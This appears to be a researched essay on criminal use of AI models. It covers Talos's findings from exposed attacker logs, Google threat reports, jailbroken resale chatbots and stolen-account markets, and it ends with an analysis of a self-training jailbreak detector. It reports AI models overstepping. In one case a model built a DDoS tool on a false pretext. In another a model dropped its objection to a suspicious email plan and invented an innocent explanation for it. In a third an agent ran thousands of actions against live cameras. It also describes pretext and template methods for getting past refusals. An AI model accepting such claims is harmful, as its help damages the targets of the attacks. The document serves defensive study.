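The finding that nobody persisted is already out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described state-linked groups that gave Gemini false expert roles, and one that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software vulnerabilities. The November 2026 edition described a wider move from basic prompting to teams of autonomous AI agents. Simple methods had not disappeared, and some had worked better than the pasted templates. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that hackers had lied about who they were to get help that Google would otherwise have blocked.

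## A DDoS operator who claimed to be testing his own network

Someone with little grasp of programming got an AI model to build a DDoS tool by claiming to be testing the protection on a home network. Talos, the threat-intelligence team of the networking company Cisco, revealed the conversation in August 2026 in its study *Keep going bro, you've got this*. The operator used a pretext instead of a jailbreak template, and the model had built the basic tool before it started to object.

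The state-backed group in Google's January 2025 study pasted public jailbreak prompts to ask for a DDoS tool and, according to Google, failed. The two cases can't show which method works better, because Talos doesn't name the model its operator used, and the people and requests also differed.

### Logs left on attackers' own machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave files on the user's computer, even though the model usually runs on the provider's machines. These include prompt logs, which record what the user typed and often what the model did in response. Talos studied logs that attackers had exposed online by mistake, according to Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader there (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Some of the logs came with instruction files, code, lists of targets and stolen data.

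A provider can see every account on its own service, but it usually can't see what people do after they leave, as with Google and the group in the 2025 case. Talos sometimes could. A Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in an app. That model's provider would have seen only its model refusing, but Talos saw the hacker switch to an uncensored model, which did the work.

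The logs are biased toward people careless enough to expose them. They may also overrepresent successful misuse, since someone whose first request was refused is less likely to have left a server full of working tools. Talos also had to guess who people were from their language, file names and targets, whereas a provider would have account details.

The material also had gaps. Talos couldn't recover some text files that came up in the DDoS conversation. For a French-speaking hacker, it had instruction files, code and results, but no conversation. In a cryptocurrency-mining case, it had the conversations, but they didn't show that AI had helped make the mining tools.

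Cisco also has a commercial interest here, but the opposite one to Google's. It sells security products, and Biasini told companies, "Don't trust model guardrails."

### The tool came before the refusals

The operator first said they had developed DDoS protection for their home network and wanted to test it. The model asked some questions to confirm the target and then agreed to help. The decision was defensible at the time, because people do test their own systems by flooding them with traffic.

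The questions soon showed that the operator didn't understand the code and was leaving all the development to the model. The operator also called the tests "attacks", a word Talos says most people doing stress tests don't use. The model still supplied the basic tool.

The operator then complained for the first time that bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android TVs. As they asked for one change after another, the model began to object. Talos thinks it probably did so because of the number of devices connecting to the new system. The operator appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to be testing a home network.

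The operator insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines (simulated computers). The model rejected this claim, and the argument continued for a long time. Once the model started refusing, it mostly kept refusing, but by then the operator had the basic tool.

Late refusals still have some value against a novice, because someone who can't read the code needs help whenever it breaks. Talos notes that this operator had to keep persuading the model to continue. A competent programmer could have finished the first version alone.

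It is less clear how much the model added to what the operator could already do. Talos writes that the operator seemed to control the TVs already, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* says the operator "eventually" controlled them, implying that the tool made this possible. Talos read the logs, so its account is probably more reliable. If Talos is right, the model supplied software for an existing botnet, a network of hijacked devices. That software would be less useful to someone with no machines to send the traffic. Talos describes no actual attack, only the possibility that the operator could start selling attacks.

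A classifier that read only the first message would have had little reason to block it. The evidence built up over the conversation, first in the operator's choice of words and then in the TVs. The model could have stopped earlier.

### Permission that nobody checked

Most of the attackers in Talos's collection got models to comply, often just by stating that they had permission. Some said they owned the equipment, while others said they were hunting for bug bounties (rewards companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws) or playing capture-the-flag (a contest in which players break into systems set up for the purpose). Attackers also split up tasks, saved blanket permissions in advance, chose neutral wording or changed models. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks in the collection.

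Talos saw the same weakness across models and platforms. But "most" refers to the attackers whose files it found, so it isn't an attack success rate. Nobody sent the same requests with and without the claims, as Shen and colleagues did with templates in 2023, so we can't tell from the logs how much difference a claim made on average.

They do show how little it could take to sustain one. In four of the cases, there was evidence against the operator's story:

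| Operator's claim | Evidence against it | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a home network | Nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Built the basic tool, then objected |
| Emailing former users of their own site | Mailing lists that the operator elsewhere described as other audiences | Objected, then withdrew the objection |
| Taking part in a competition | Targets that appeared to be live camera and AI services | Carried out thousands of actions |
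| Testing their own site or server | A shared server that the operator had acknowledged wasn't part of the target | Refused some requests and carried out others |

The email case is the clearest example of a model reversing its assessment. The operator wanted to send messages to a huge collection of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model distinguished this from a company cleaning up its own mailing list and called the plan "phishing-adjacent." After the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his site, the model concluded that "the ethical question evaporates" and invented a harmless explanation for the lists' suspicious names.

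Talos checked the site's history and found complaints from 2009 to 2011. The site had asked new users for their email logins and used their address books to invite people who had never signed up. A model with web access could perhaps have found some of this. It could certainly have requested sign-up records, or at least noticed that its new explanation conflicted with the names it had just been discussing.

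The competition case had more serious consequences. Over two long sessions, a Chinese-speaking operator's assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions. It found surveillance camera recordings, some almost a day long, that anyone could reach without an account. Competition organisers normally provide practice targets, so live cameras should have raised doubts about the operator's claim to be taking part in a competition.

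Other models did ask for proof. When one user wanted to test a company's systems, the model replied that doing so without authorisation would be illegal and asked for a link to the company's bug bounty programme or a written statement of what the user was allowed to test. Another model agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, with or without a bug bounty programme.

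Those checks were sensible, but models applied them inconsistently. Sometimes a user only had to repeat that the work was for a bounty. In one conversation, the model demanded written authorisation from a Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator, but in others it helped the same operator with password attacks after a short claim of ownership.

Permission would have been easier to prove for a public bounty programme, because a model can read the programme's page to see what outsiders may test. A private client's permission is usually a document, and a model can't easily tell a real one from a forgery.

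### What novices got from it

The DDoS operator's dependence on the model fits a wider pattern Talos found, in which attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI. Unskilled users could get a project working, but it had limited functions and they struggled to improve it, while skilled users built far more capable systems.

The email operator, for example, knew a lot about bulk mail but much less about software. The AI built a large sending platform, but its messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting the mail. The platform also produced implausible statistics, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The operator spotted these problems but relied on the AI to fix them, and the AI spent much of its time repairing faults that its own changes had caused.

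The Brazilian operator tried about 1.9 million candidate passwords with no recorded success. The camera operator later asked the assistant to take over a server, and that attempt also failed. Both failures had ordinary technical causes. Because an attack can fail for such reasons even after a model agrees to help, these failures are weak evidence about the safeguards.

Poor tools can still do damage when an attacker uses them on enough targets. Talos judged the French-speaking hacker to be a novice-to-intermediate developer, whose code contained mislabelled vulnerabilities and features that didn't work as advertised. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the results held data from 54 systems, about 0.6% of the list. Without the hacker's conversations with the model, nobody can tell whether the hacker used a pretext or whether the model ever objected.

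### Students, competitors and experts in Google's reports

Google had seen similar pretexts well before the Talos study. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini refused, but when the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, it gave information that could help exploit the system. The hacker later used the same pretext for phishing and for developing tools to control hacked web servers.

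An Iranian group known as TEMP.Zagros posed as a student working on a final university project, or as the author of a paper. Gemini refused requests from the group, and Google doesn't say how much the pretext helped. The group also gave Gemini a script to work on that revealed what it was really doing, because it contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's operations.

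In Google's 2026 reports, hackers increasingly presented their requests as expert security work. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher, gave Gemini an expert role and had it analyse test results for specific American targets. Google acknowledged that this blurred the line between a routine security assessment and preparation for an attack. In May, the Threat Intelligence Group described another China-linked group, UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group studied the software in routers and other devices.

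By then some hackers were handing whole tasks to AI agents. A suspected Chinese hacker had targeted a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with agents that could choose their own tools and check the weaknesses they found. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* that another hacker had used Gemini's command-line assistant as an agent and had told it he was an authorised penetration tester, someone a company allows to attack its systems to find flaws.

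Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, recounts a case from Google's September 2026 report in which attackers took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal logins with a coding chatbot. They supplied a prompt and a set of instructions, and the system handled much of the scanning and troubleshooting. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the attackers as TeamPCP, a criminal group that was already attacking software supply chains, so the campaign doesn't show AI turning beginners into experts.

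In November Google described a server that hackers had left exposed, much like the sources of the Talos logs. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), the server held stolen data and an AI system designed to study software updates, work out which flaws they fixed and attack computers that hadn't installed them. Google didn't disclose how many attacks had succeeded. Some AI-written exploits had failed, and the tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues," but faster and on a larger scale.

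A false claim does more harm when an agent accepts it than when a chatbot does, because instead of giving a bad answer, the agent may act on the claim thousands of times before anyone looks, as the camera operator's assistant did. The software can also look legitimate. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers break-ins that use agentic penetration-testing frameworks, which honest testers also have reason to run.

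### Whether expert framing is a jailbreak

Google's May report called UNC2814's prompts "persona-driven jailbreaking." *Mark of the Prompt*, a security blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that Google applied the label because of who typed the prompt. Researchers regularly look for flaws in routers, and the post argues that nobody would have called the same text a jailbreak if a Google analyst or an engineer at the manufacturer had sent it. It also argues that giving a model context is a normal way to get a useful answer. State hackers may well be skilled security researchers, so their claims of expertise could be true.

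The post's best point is that, to establish that the framing was a jailbreak, Google would have to show that Gemini refused the same request without it. Google published no such test. If Gemini would have answered the plain question anyway, the expert role was ordinary prompting, perhaps meant to improve the answer.

The objection is weaker against the competition pretext from November 2025, where Gemini refused at first and helped after the hacker changed the story. One conversation isn't a controlled test, because a model's answers vary and the second request may have differed in other ways. But it is much better evidence than the router example, and calling the Gemini episode a jailbreak seems fair.

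Giving the model a role is different from making a claim about the user. A prompt that tells a model to act as an auditor doesn't identify the user, so it can't be a lie about who they are. The DDoS operator, by contrast, claimed to be testing his own network, and the model would presumably have treated an openly hostile request with more suspicion. Honest professionals also give models expert roles, so calling every such prompt a jailbreak would make the term nearly useless.

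The same argument came up in June 2026 over an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable. According to an account posted by Willison (2026), it involved experts asking for help to find and fix bugs.

Even with agreed terminology, a provider can't verify a claim of permission from text alone. Google conceded that the competition prompts used by the hacker in its case would have been harmless from a real competitor. Talos had similar difficulty despite having far more material. It judged that one bug hunter, with written limits on what to test and more than 40 documented findings, was probably legitimate. In other cases, it had prompts, files and results but couldn't tell whether the person was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model.

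This is also why Google looks at who sent a prompt. The blogger is right that Google can ban one person for a prompt it answers for another. Considering the sender is a reasonable way to enforce rules about use if the provider has identified the person correctly, though it would be a poor way to define a jailbreak. Outsiders usually can't check whether the identification is correct, and the post is right to press Google on it.

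Refusing all such requests would hurt defenders. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who test security for a living. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* asked him whether attackers would always find a way, and he replied that it was "really tough, honestly, to see a path forward." Defenders in the middle of an incident also need the model to answer. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* advises security teams to measure how often models refuse them and suggests an unrestricted local model as one option for refused prompts. If many teams did that, stricter refusals would move legitimate work, as well as attacks, to models the provider can't monitor. This is one argument for verifying security professionals and giving them wider access.

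### Why template matching misses a pretext

Unlike a copied template, a pretext may be only a sentence long, and people can write it in their own words, so a list of known pretexts would miss new wordings. A classifier trained on meaning could better detect claims of permission, but it would also detect all the true ones.

The second problem is harder to fix than the first. How much a piece of text $s$ should raise suspicion depends on how much more often attackers write it than honest users do:

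$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid s)}{P(\text{honest}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{attacker})}{P(s\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

The last fraction is the ratio of attackers to honest users before anyone reads the text. The fraction before it measures how much the text changes that ratio. It can be very large for a known jailbreak template, because few people paste one for an innocent reason, but it may be close to 1 for a claim of authorised testing.

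In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people ask a model security questions, and 100 of them are attackers. If 10% of the attackers and 0.01% of the others paste a known template, a perfect matcher flags about 10 attackers and 10 honest users. If 30% of the attackers and 10% of the others say they have permission to test a system, a perfect detector of that claim flags 30 attackers and 9,990 honest users. More accurate detection wouldn't help in the second case, because a perfect detector already finds every claim but can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

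Matching can still catch a pretext when software sends it, because the wording is then often fixed. Google's May report described PROMPTSPY, Android malware with a prewritten prompt that gave Gemini a harmless role. Once investigators have a copy of such a program, a provider can search for its prompt much as it would for a shared template. But HONESTCUE, malware described in the February report, sent Gemini a fixed coding request that probably nobody would have considered malicious without knowing its source. A looser search for similar requests could therefore flag ordinary programmers.

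The DDoS operator wrote to the model himself and opened by claiming to be testing his own network. An honest user could have said the same. The nearly 2,000 televisions revealed what he was doing, and a search for known jailbreak text would not have found them.

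## Phishing kits and the sale of jailbreaks and model access

Someone who wants a phishing page can just ask for a website, unlike the DDoS operator, who gave a reason for wanting software that floods a network. A phishing kit is a ready-made package of fake web pages and scripts for stealing logins or money. In November 2025 Google found one, which it named COINBAIT, that imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange. Google judged that AI tools had probably sped up its construction. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group linked part of the activity to UNC5356, a criminal group that uses text messages and phone calls to target customers of financial and cryptocurrency companies.

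### What pointed to AI in COINBAIT

The strongest clue was a component in the kit's code named after Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites and apps from written descriptions. The kit's pages also loaded images from Lovable's servers. Google's other two clues are weaker. One was that the kit was a complex app built with React, a popular toolkit for web interfaces, but many programmers write such apps by hand. The other was a set of wordy status messages left in the code. They reported each step of the theft, such as saving a password the victim had typed or fetching recovery phrases from the database. (A recovery phrase is a list of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet, so anyone who has it can take the money.)

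If Google is right that a model wrote those messages, a model probably also wrote some of the code that handled the stolen data. That code is harder to mistake for legitimate work than the page's design is, since a real exchange has no reason to store every password a visitor tries. But the criminals could have added it later with another tool, and the finished kit doesn't show who wrote which line.

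There is no public evidence that anyone used a jailbreak template to build COINBAIT. Google doesn't mention one, but that doesn't rule one out, because Google worked from the kit's code and published none of the builder's prompts. Any record of those prompts would be with Lovable. The builder may not have needed a jailbreak. Google made up an example of a prompt that could produce such a kit, a one-line request for a wallet-recovery page in the style of a well-known exchange.

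An honest designer could send that request. Designers imitate famous sites for practice, agencies build pages for the companies that own the brands, and security teams make fake login pages to train staff. Login forms, databases and administrator panels are standard parts of a website. Whether a page is phishing depends on where it appears, who receives the passwords and who gets the link, and the request needn't mention any of these. Google's Gemini could more easily refuse the hackers who asked it outright for ways to phish Gmail users. A company that hosts the finished page may have a better chance than the model of catching it, because the host can see that a page with a famous exchange's name is at an unrelated address.

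Google also saw some evidence that COINBAIT was supplied as a service to several criminal groups. If so, most of the people using it never wrote a prompt, because they used pages someone else had made and only had to find victims.

### Xanthorox and the model behind it

The developer of Xanthorox, a chatbot announced in October 2024, went further and sold what was supposedly a new AI. Xanthorox still used existing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most AI products run, but the developer advertised that it ran custom models on private servers and didn't depend on companies such as OpenAI or Google. The advertising also said that Xanthorox could write malware, though the developer insisted that it was for ethical hacking and research. In April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) wrongly reported that Xanthorox had abandoned existing foundation models.

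In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro describe testing the chatbot. It readily revealed its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the customer's first message. The operator's instructions were to disregard its guidelines and moral limits, and to behave like a flirtatious woman. Xanthorox's additional training seemed to serve the same two purposes. The researchers wondered why someone who owned a model would put so much effort into jailbreaking it when models without safeguards were available for free. When they asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it ran on Gemini Pro.

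A chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence of which model it runs on, because models can misidentify themselves. But Google confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its policies, and Google's February 2026 report concluded that several commercial AI products, including Gemini, powered the service. Google says it disabled all the accounts and projects it had identified as belonging to Xanthorox.

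The chatbot wrote two pieces of malicious code that the researchers found readable and effective. But it couldn't browse the internet, and it had no stolen data or information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. Its owner threatened to close the account of any customer who made phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the operator of such a service has to restrict customers because their requests go to a provider that may be monitoring them. By monitoring requests, a provider can therefore restrain customers whose names it doesn't know.

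Investigators found similar gaps between advertising and product in three other cases in 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a subscription that the security company Sophos tested. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) covers research by the security company ThreatDown. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes ordinary models sold as "hacker AI". Experts from ITMO University and the security company Positive Technologies had studied one service's leaked source code.

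| Service | Seller's claim | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | Custom models on private servers | Commercial models, including Gemini, with a jailbreak in the system prompt |
| Subscription described by Markovic | Its own model with 120 billion parameters | Possibly Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, an assessment Sophos made with low confidence |
| Chatbot described by Todd | No filters or guardrails | Jailbroken access to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI |
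| Service described by Kommersant | Automatic scanning of networks and viruses that change their own code | An open-weight Mistral model that summarised public articles |

A falsely advertised service may still answer harmful requests. Sophos asked the cheapest version of the subscription for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it supplied source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test didn't show whether it worked.

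### What buyers pay for

Access to Xanthorox's web version cost $300 a month. Customers got a capable model and a hidden prompt template that someone else had written and would presumably fix when it stopped working, so they typed only their own request. Unlike someone who copies a free template, a subscriber doesn't have to find one or check that it works, and doesn't need an account with the model's provider.

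*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by Rapid7, another security company, similarly concludes that sellers offer packaging and access more than new technology. They provide subscriptions, support channels and promises of privacy, much as ordinary software companies do. Rapid7 found that some services were little more than public models at inflated prices, and that many were short-lived or deceptive. After the creator of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, closed it in August 2023, other sellers used the name for services that shared none of its code.

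People were already selling other people's models this way in 2023. For *Malla* (2024), an academic study of criminal services built on language models, researchers collected 25 listings for such services from nine underground markets and forums between April and October 2023. They also studied a larger set of projects with their own web pages, and found 127 different jailbreak prompts on the pages of 143 of these projects. Since there were fewer prompts than projects, at least some operators must have been using the same text.

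*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a post by people who said they had developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot and were withdrawing it. They complained about their press coverage and said the product was just an unrestricted chatbot. Anyone could get the same or better answers, they wrote, by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT or by running the open-weight model they had used, which had only six billion parameters. The researchers couldn't confirm who wrote the post, but sellers rarely have a reason to belittle their own product.

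Convenience can be worth paying for even when the work behind it is trivial, but it is less clear whether many people pay. The service in Kommersant's article had more than 4,000 registered users, and about 200 of them (5%) had bought access. Hughes and colleagues also saw far more requests for free access to criminal chatbots than accounts of using them successfully.

Their study is the best independent check on this market, because it draws on forum posts instead of a security company's selected examples. The researchers gathered 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with criminal chatbots. Users more often complained that it took an expert to make the code work.

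Successful criminals may keep quiet about their methods. Hughes and colleagues reply that anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would gain status on the forums and could use it to advertise, so some evidence should have surfaced. That argument is fairly convincing for forum users who want customers or admiration, but weaker for organised crime groups and state hackers, whom the study didn't set out to cover.

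### Old prompts that stay on offer

The trade in prompts themselves is even less reliable. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes activity the security company Bitsight saw between July 2025 and July 2026. Prompts from 2023 were still circulating, and one forum advertisement for a free ChatGPT jailbreak had been up since that year. Stevens writes that much of the early copy-and-paste activity was unverified and often didn't work.

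An old advertisement doesn't show that anyone still uses the prompt. Leaving the advertisement up takes no effort, and a newcomer can't tell whether the prompt still works without trying it. JailbreakChat at least let visitors withdraw their votes when a template stopped working.

Forum posts suggest that jailbreak templates now stop working quickly. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. These complaints aren't a controlled measurement, but they agree with the decline that researchers have found in tests of published jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues take the complaints as evidence that safeguards hinder unskilled criminals.

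Users responded partly by sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which they could run on their own computers. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user replaces it, so an old template that works on it will keep working. But at least on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, these models were slower and much less capable, and needed expensive hardware.

Sellers can also escape patches by running an open-weight model, which Markovic notes gives them more control and a product that lasts longer. The subscription that Sophos tested was advertised as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Kommersant reports an estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. If that is right, a jailbreak of a leading model gives a criminal at most about a year's advantage over someone who waits for an open one.

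Bitsight also saw users move from single prompts to repeatable workflows, in which software resends failed requests and tests them on several models. Building these workflows takes more skill than pasting a template, but using finished software bought from someone else may not. Stevens gives no figures for how common the workflows are or how often they succeed. Most of the post covers the risk to companies whose AI agents can read files and run commands, which would also concern Bitsight's customers.

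Sellers also try to profit from new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the next day a forum user claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics. Shortly before that, another person had claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, without giving a price. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records both claims but reports no test of either. ZeroFox, which sells intelligence about such threats, warned that such offers "pose significant security concerns" and thought it almost certain that highly motivated criminals were behind the trade. The posts it found are good evidence that people advertise jailbreaks for new models, but not that the jailbreaks work.

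Buyers now share some of this scepticism. An academic study described in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* found forum users arguing over the quality of AI services and worrying that sellers were secretly recording what they typed.

### The price of a stolen account

Other criminals buy ordinary access to a good model. Google's September 2026 study found rising demand for stolen accounts for Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools, and Mitchell reports that their average price had more than doubled that year. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% on legitimate subscription prices. Google's researchers saw discounts of up to 97%, according to iFeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview that Google's John Hultquist gave to the Financial Times.

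The account's owner often pays for the unauthorised use. Kirk, who works for the identity-security company Okta, describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for AI use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. A stolen account also hides who is using it, which limits what a ban can achieve.

Kasada, which sells protection against automated fraud, reported that average sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal markets it monitors rose from six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, about 640 times as many. Because the starting number was so small, one large seller or a change in what Kasada was able to see could explain much of the increase. The figure supports the finding that the trade grew, but it is weak evidence that criminal use of AI grew by anywhere near as much.

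Higher prices are also hard to interpret. Demand may have risen because the models became more useful to criminals, as Google's description suggests, but providers may also have made accounts scarcer by closing more of them. Not every buyer wants to use the model for crime. Some may only want a cheaper subscription, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China are getting around regional restrictions.

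A stolen account doesn't come with a jailbreak, so its buyer faces the same refusals and classifiers as its owner did. People who pay for one presumably expect the model to do much of what they want without a template. The forum posts fit that explanation. Hughes and colleagues found that experienced programmers used chatbots mainly for routine coding help, such as fixing errors they would once have searched for online. One forum user warned others that AI was eroding their programming skills, but made an exception for people who only wanted to produce scams, and added that AI seemed to work for phishing too.

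## A detector that learns to recognise copied templates

A template that thousands of people paste unchanged should be easy to detect, but a detector trained on current templates may miss the new ones people switch to months later. To measure how fast this happens, Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They released it in April 2025 along with two defences. One is a detector that retrains itself every week on its own judgements. The other, active monitoring, tests what a suspected template makes a model do, regardless of the template's wording.

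### Rebuilding ten months of traffic

Privacy rules kept the researchers from using a provider's real traffic, so they reconstructed it. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, they simulated ten choices a day from JailbreakChat, based on the site's votes. A template enters the simulation on the day its net votes peaked, which they treated as the day it became widely known.

The other 900 or so come from the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues removed the single-purpose role-plays, which left 1,638 prompts. They searched these for phrases typical of universal templates, read the 318 matches, and confirmed 223 as universal jailbreaks. They then sorted the other 1,320 by hand and found 715 more. Most of the rest could not be reused as jailbreaks, because they suited only one request, were harmful requests with no template, or were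 instructions to the reader.

Almost none of these templates came with a harmful request, so the researchers added a different one to each. That way, a detector couldn't score well by memorising the requests.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat's logged conversations, which also contain jailbreaks. To find these, the researchers sent every prompt to Mistral, a small open-weight model, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag toxic replies. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced flagged replies and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed on Mistral would have stayed among the harmless prompts, where catching it would count as a false positive.

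The dataset makes detection look somewhat easier than it is. About three-quarters of the 3,900 jailbreaks reuse the same 74 templates, so a template the detector has learned will appear many more times. This repetition is realistic for copied prompts, but it means the jailbreaks provide far fewer than 3,900 different tests. The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also come from different sources, so a detector may have learned to tell forum text from chat logs as well as jailbreaks from ordinary requests. It can't have relied on unpleasant subjects alone, because more than 1,100 of the harmless prompts had received a reply flagged as toxic.

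### How a fixed detector got worse

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of prompts, which people had labelled, and then did not update it for nine months. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that time.

That is a serious decline for a detector, but after nine months without an update it still recognised more than 94% of the jailbreaks, which shows how little the templates had changed. Its confidence fell gradually instead of dropping sharply when a new template became popular, and this slow drift makes the first defence possible.

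### Weekly self-training

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain the detector on them, but nobody could afford to label all of a chatbot's traffic. Self-training uses the detector's own labels instead:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week as a jailbreak or harmless.
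3. The researchers add those prompts to the training data and treat the labels as correct.
4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it to label the next week.

A detector can improve by training on its own labels, even without outside information about which were right, because it gains new examples. Suppose a new template resembles an old one closely enough for the detector to catch it. Training on that correct label teaches the next detector the new wording, so it can recognise a further variant that the original might have missed. This works only if each new template differs slightly from earlier ones. If a template looks nothing like its predecessors, the detector will label it harmless, and retraining may teach the next version to let it through.

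The results were better than one might expect. Over the nine months, self-training did as well as retraining on perfect human labels:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta | 13.1% | Not reported |
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
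| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The two columns explain why the paper's abstract and first table give different figures. The abstract uses the stricter 0.1% setting, where self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. The paper's table uses the looser 1% setting, where the share fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. A detector allowed more false alarms will miss fewer jailbreaks, so a false negative rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

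Piet and colleagues then made the conditions worse. In the next table, every detector has a false positive rate of 1%:

| Setup | Missed, no retraining | Missed, own labels | Missed, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels to start | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of human labels to start | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| A model about a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Training only a final layer of the original model | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

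With only a week of human labels, self-training was slightly worse than doing nothing. All four setups did well when trained on human labels instead of their own, so the models could evidently learn the new templates, and the problem was the labels they had generated. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only once, so differences of half a percentage point could be chance, but the gaps between the last two columns in the lower rows are too large to dismiss as chance.

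To save money, the researchers also tried retraining the detector on only the half of each week's prompts that it was least sure about, since those should contain the most new information. The share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, again slightly worse than with no retraining. The attempt failed for a related reason. A detector is most likely to have mislabelled the prompts it is least sure about. The easy prompts seem to keep the training data mostly correct, even though the detector has little left to learn from them.

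How often the detector needed retraining depended on how much human-labelled data it started with. When it started with a full month of labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the final month of data. When it started with one week of labels, retraining every two months did no better than not retraining at all, at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

### What a false positive rate costs

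Take again a million prompts that include 1,000 jailbreaks. (The real share of jailbreaks varies by service, and providers don't usually publish it.) For the self-trained detector, the two false positive rates give:

| | At 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 997 | 998 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
| False alarms per jailbreak caught | About 1 | About 10 |

Accepting the higher rate would catch one more jailbreak but cause 8,991 more false alarms. Retraining is a much better way to catch more jailbreaks. At the 0.1% rate, the detector trained only once would catch 958 of the 1,000, so self-training catches 39 more without adding any false alarms.

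In general, if a share $r$ of prompts are jailbreaks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

where $t$ is the share of jailbreaks caught and $f$ is the false positive rate. Rare jailbreaks make the result worse. If only 100 of the million prompts were jailbreaks, even the 0.1% rate would give about ten false alarms for each one caught.

By the same arithmetic, self-training may work less well when jailbreaks are rare, and the experiment couldn't settle whether it does. About one prompt in six in JailbreaksOverTime is a jailbreak. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 of the dataset's harmless prompts and correctly flag nearly 3,900 jailbreaks, so almost everything it flagged would be a jailbreak. On traffic with one jailbreak per thousand prompts, about half the flagged prompts would be harmless. Training on those labels every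 week could teach the detector to flag more and more innocent users. A provider could have people check only the flagged prompts, about 2,000 in every million, which is far less work than labelling everything, but they would miss the jailbreaks that the detector had labelled harmless.

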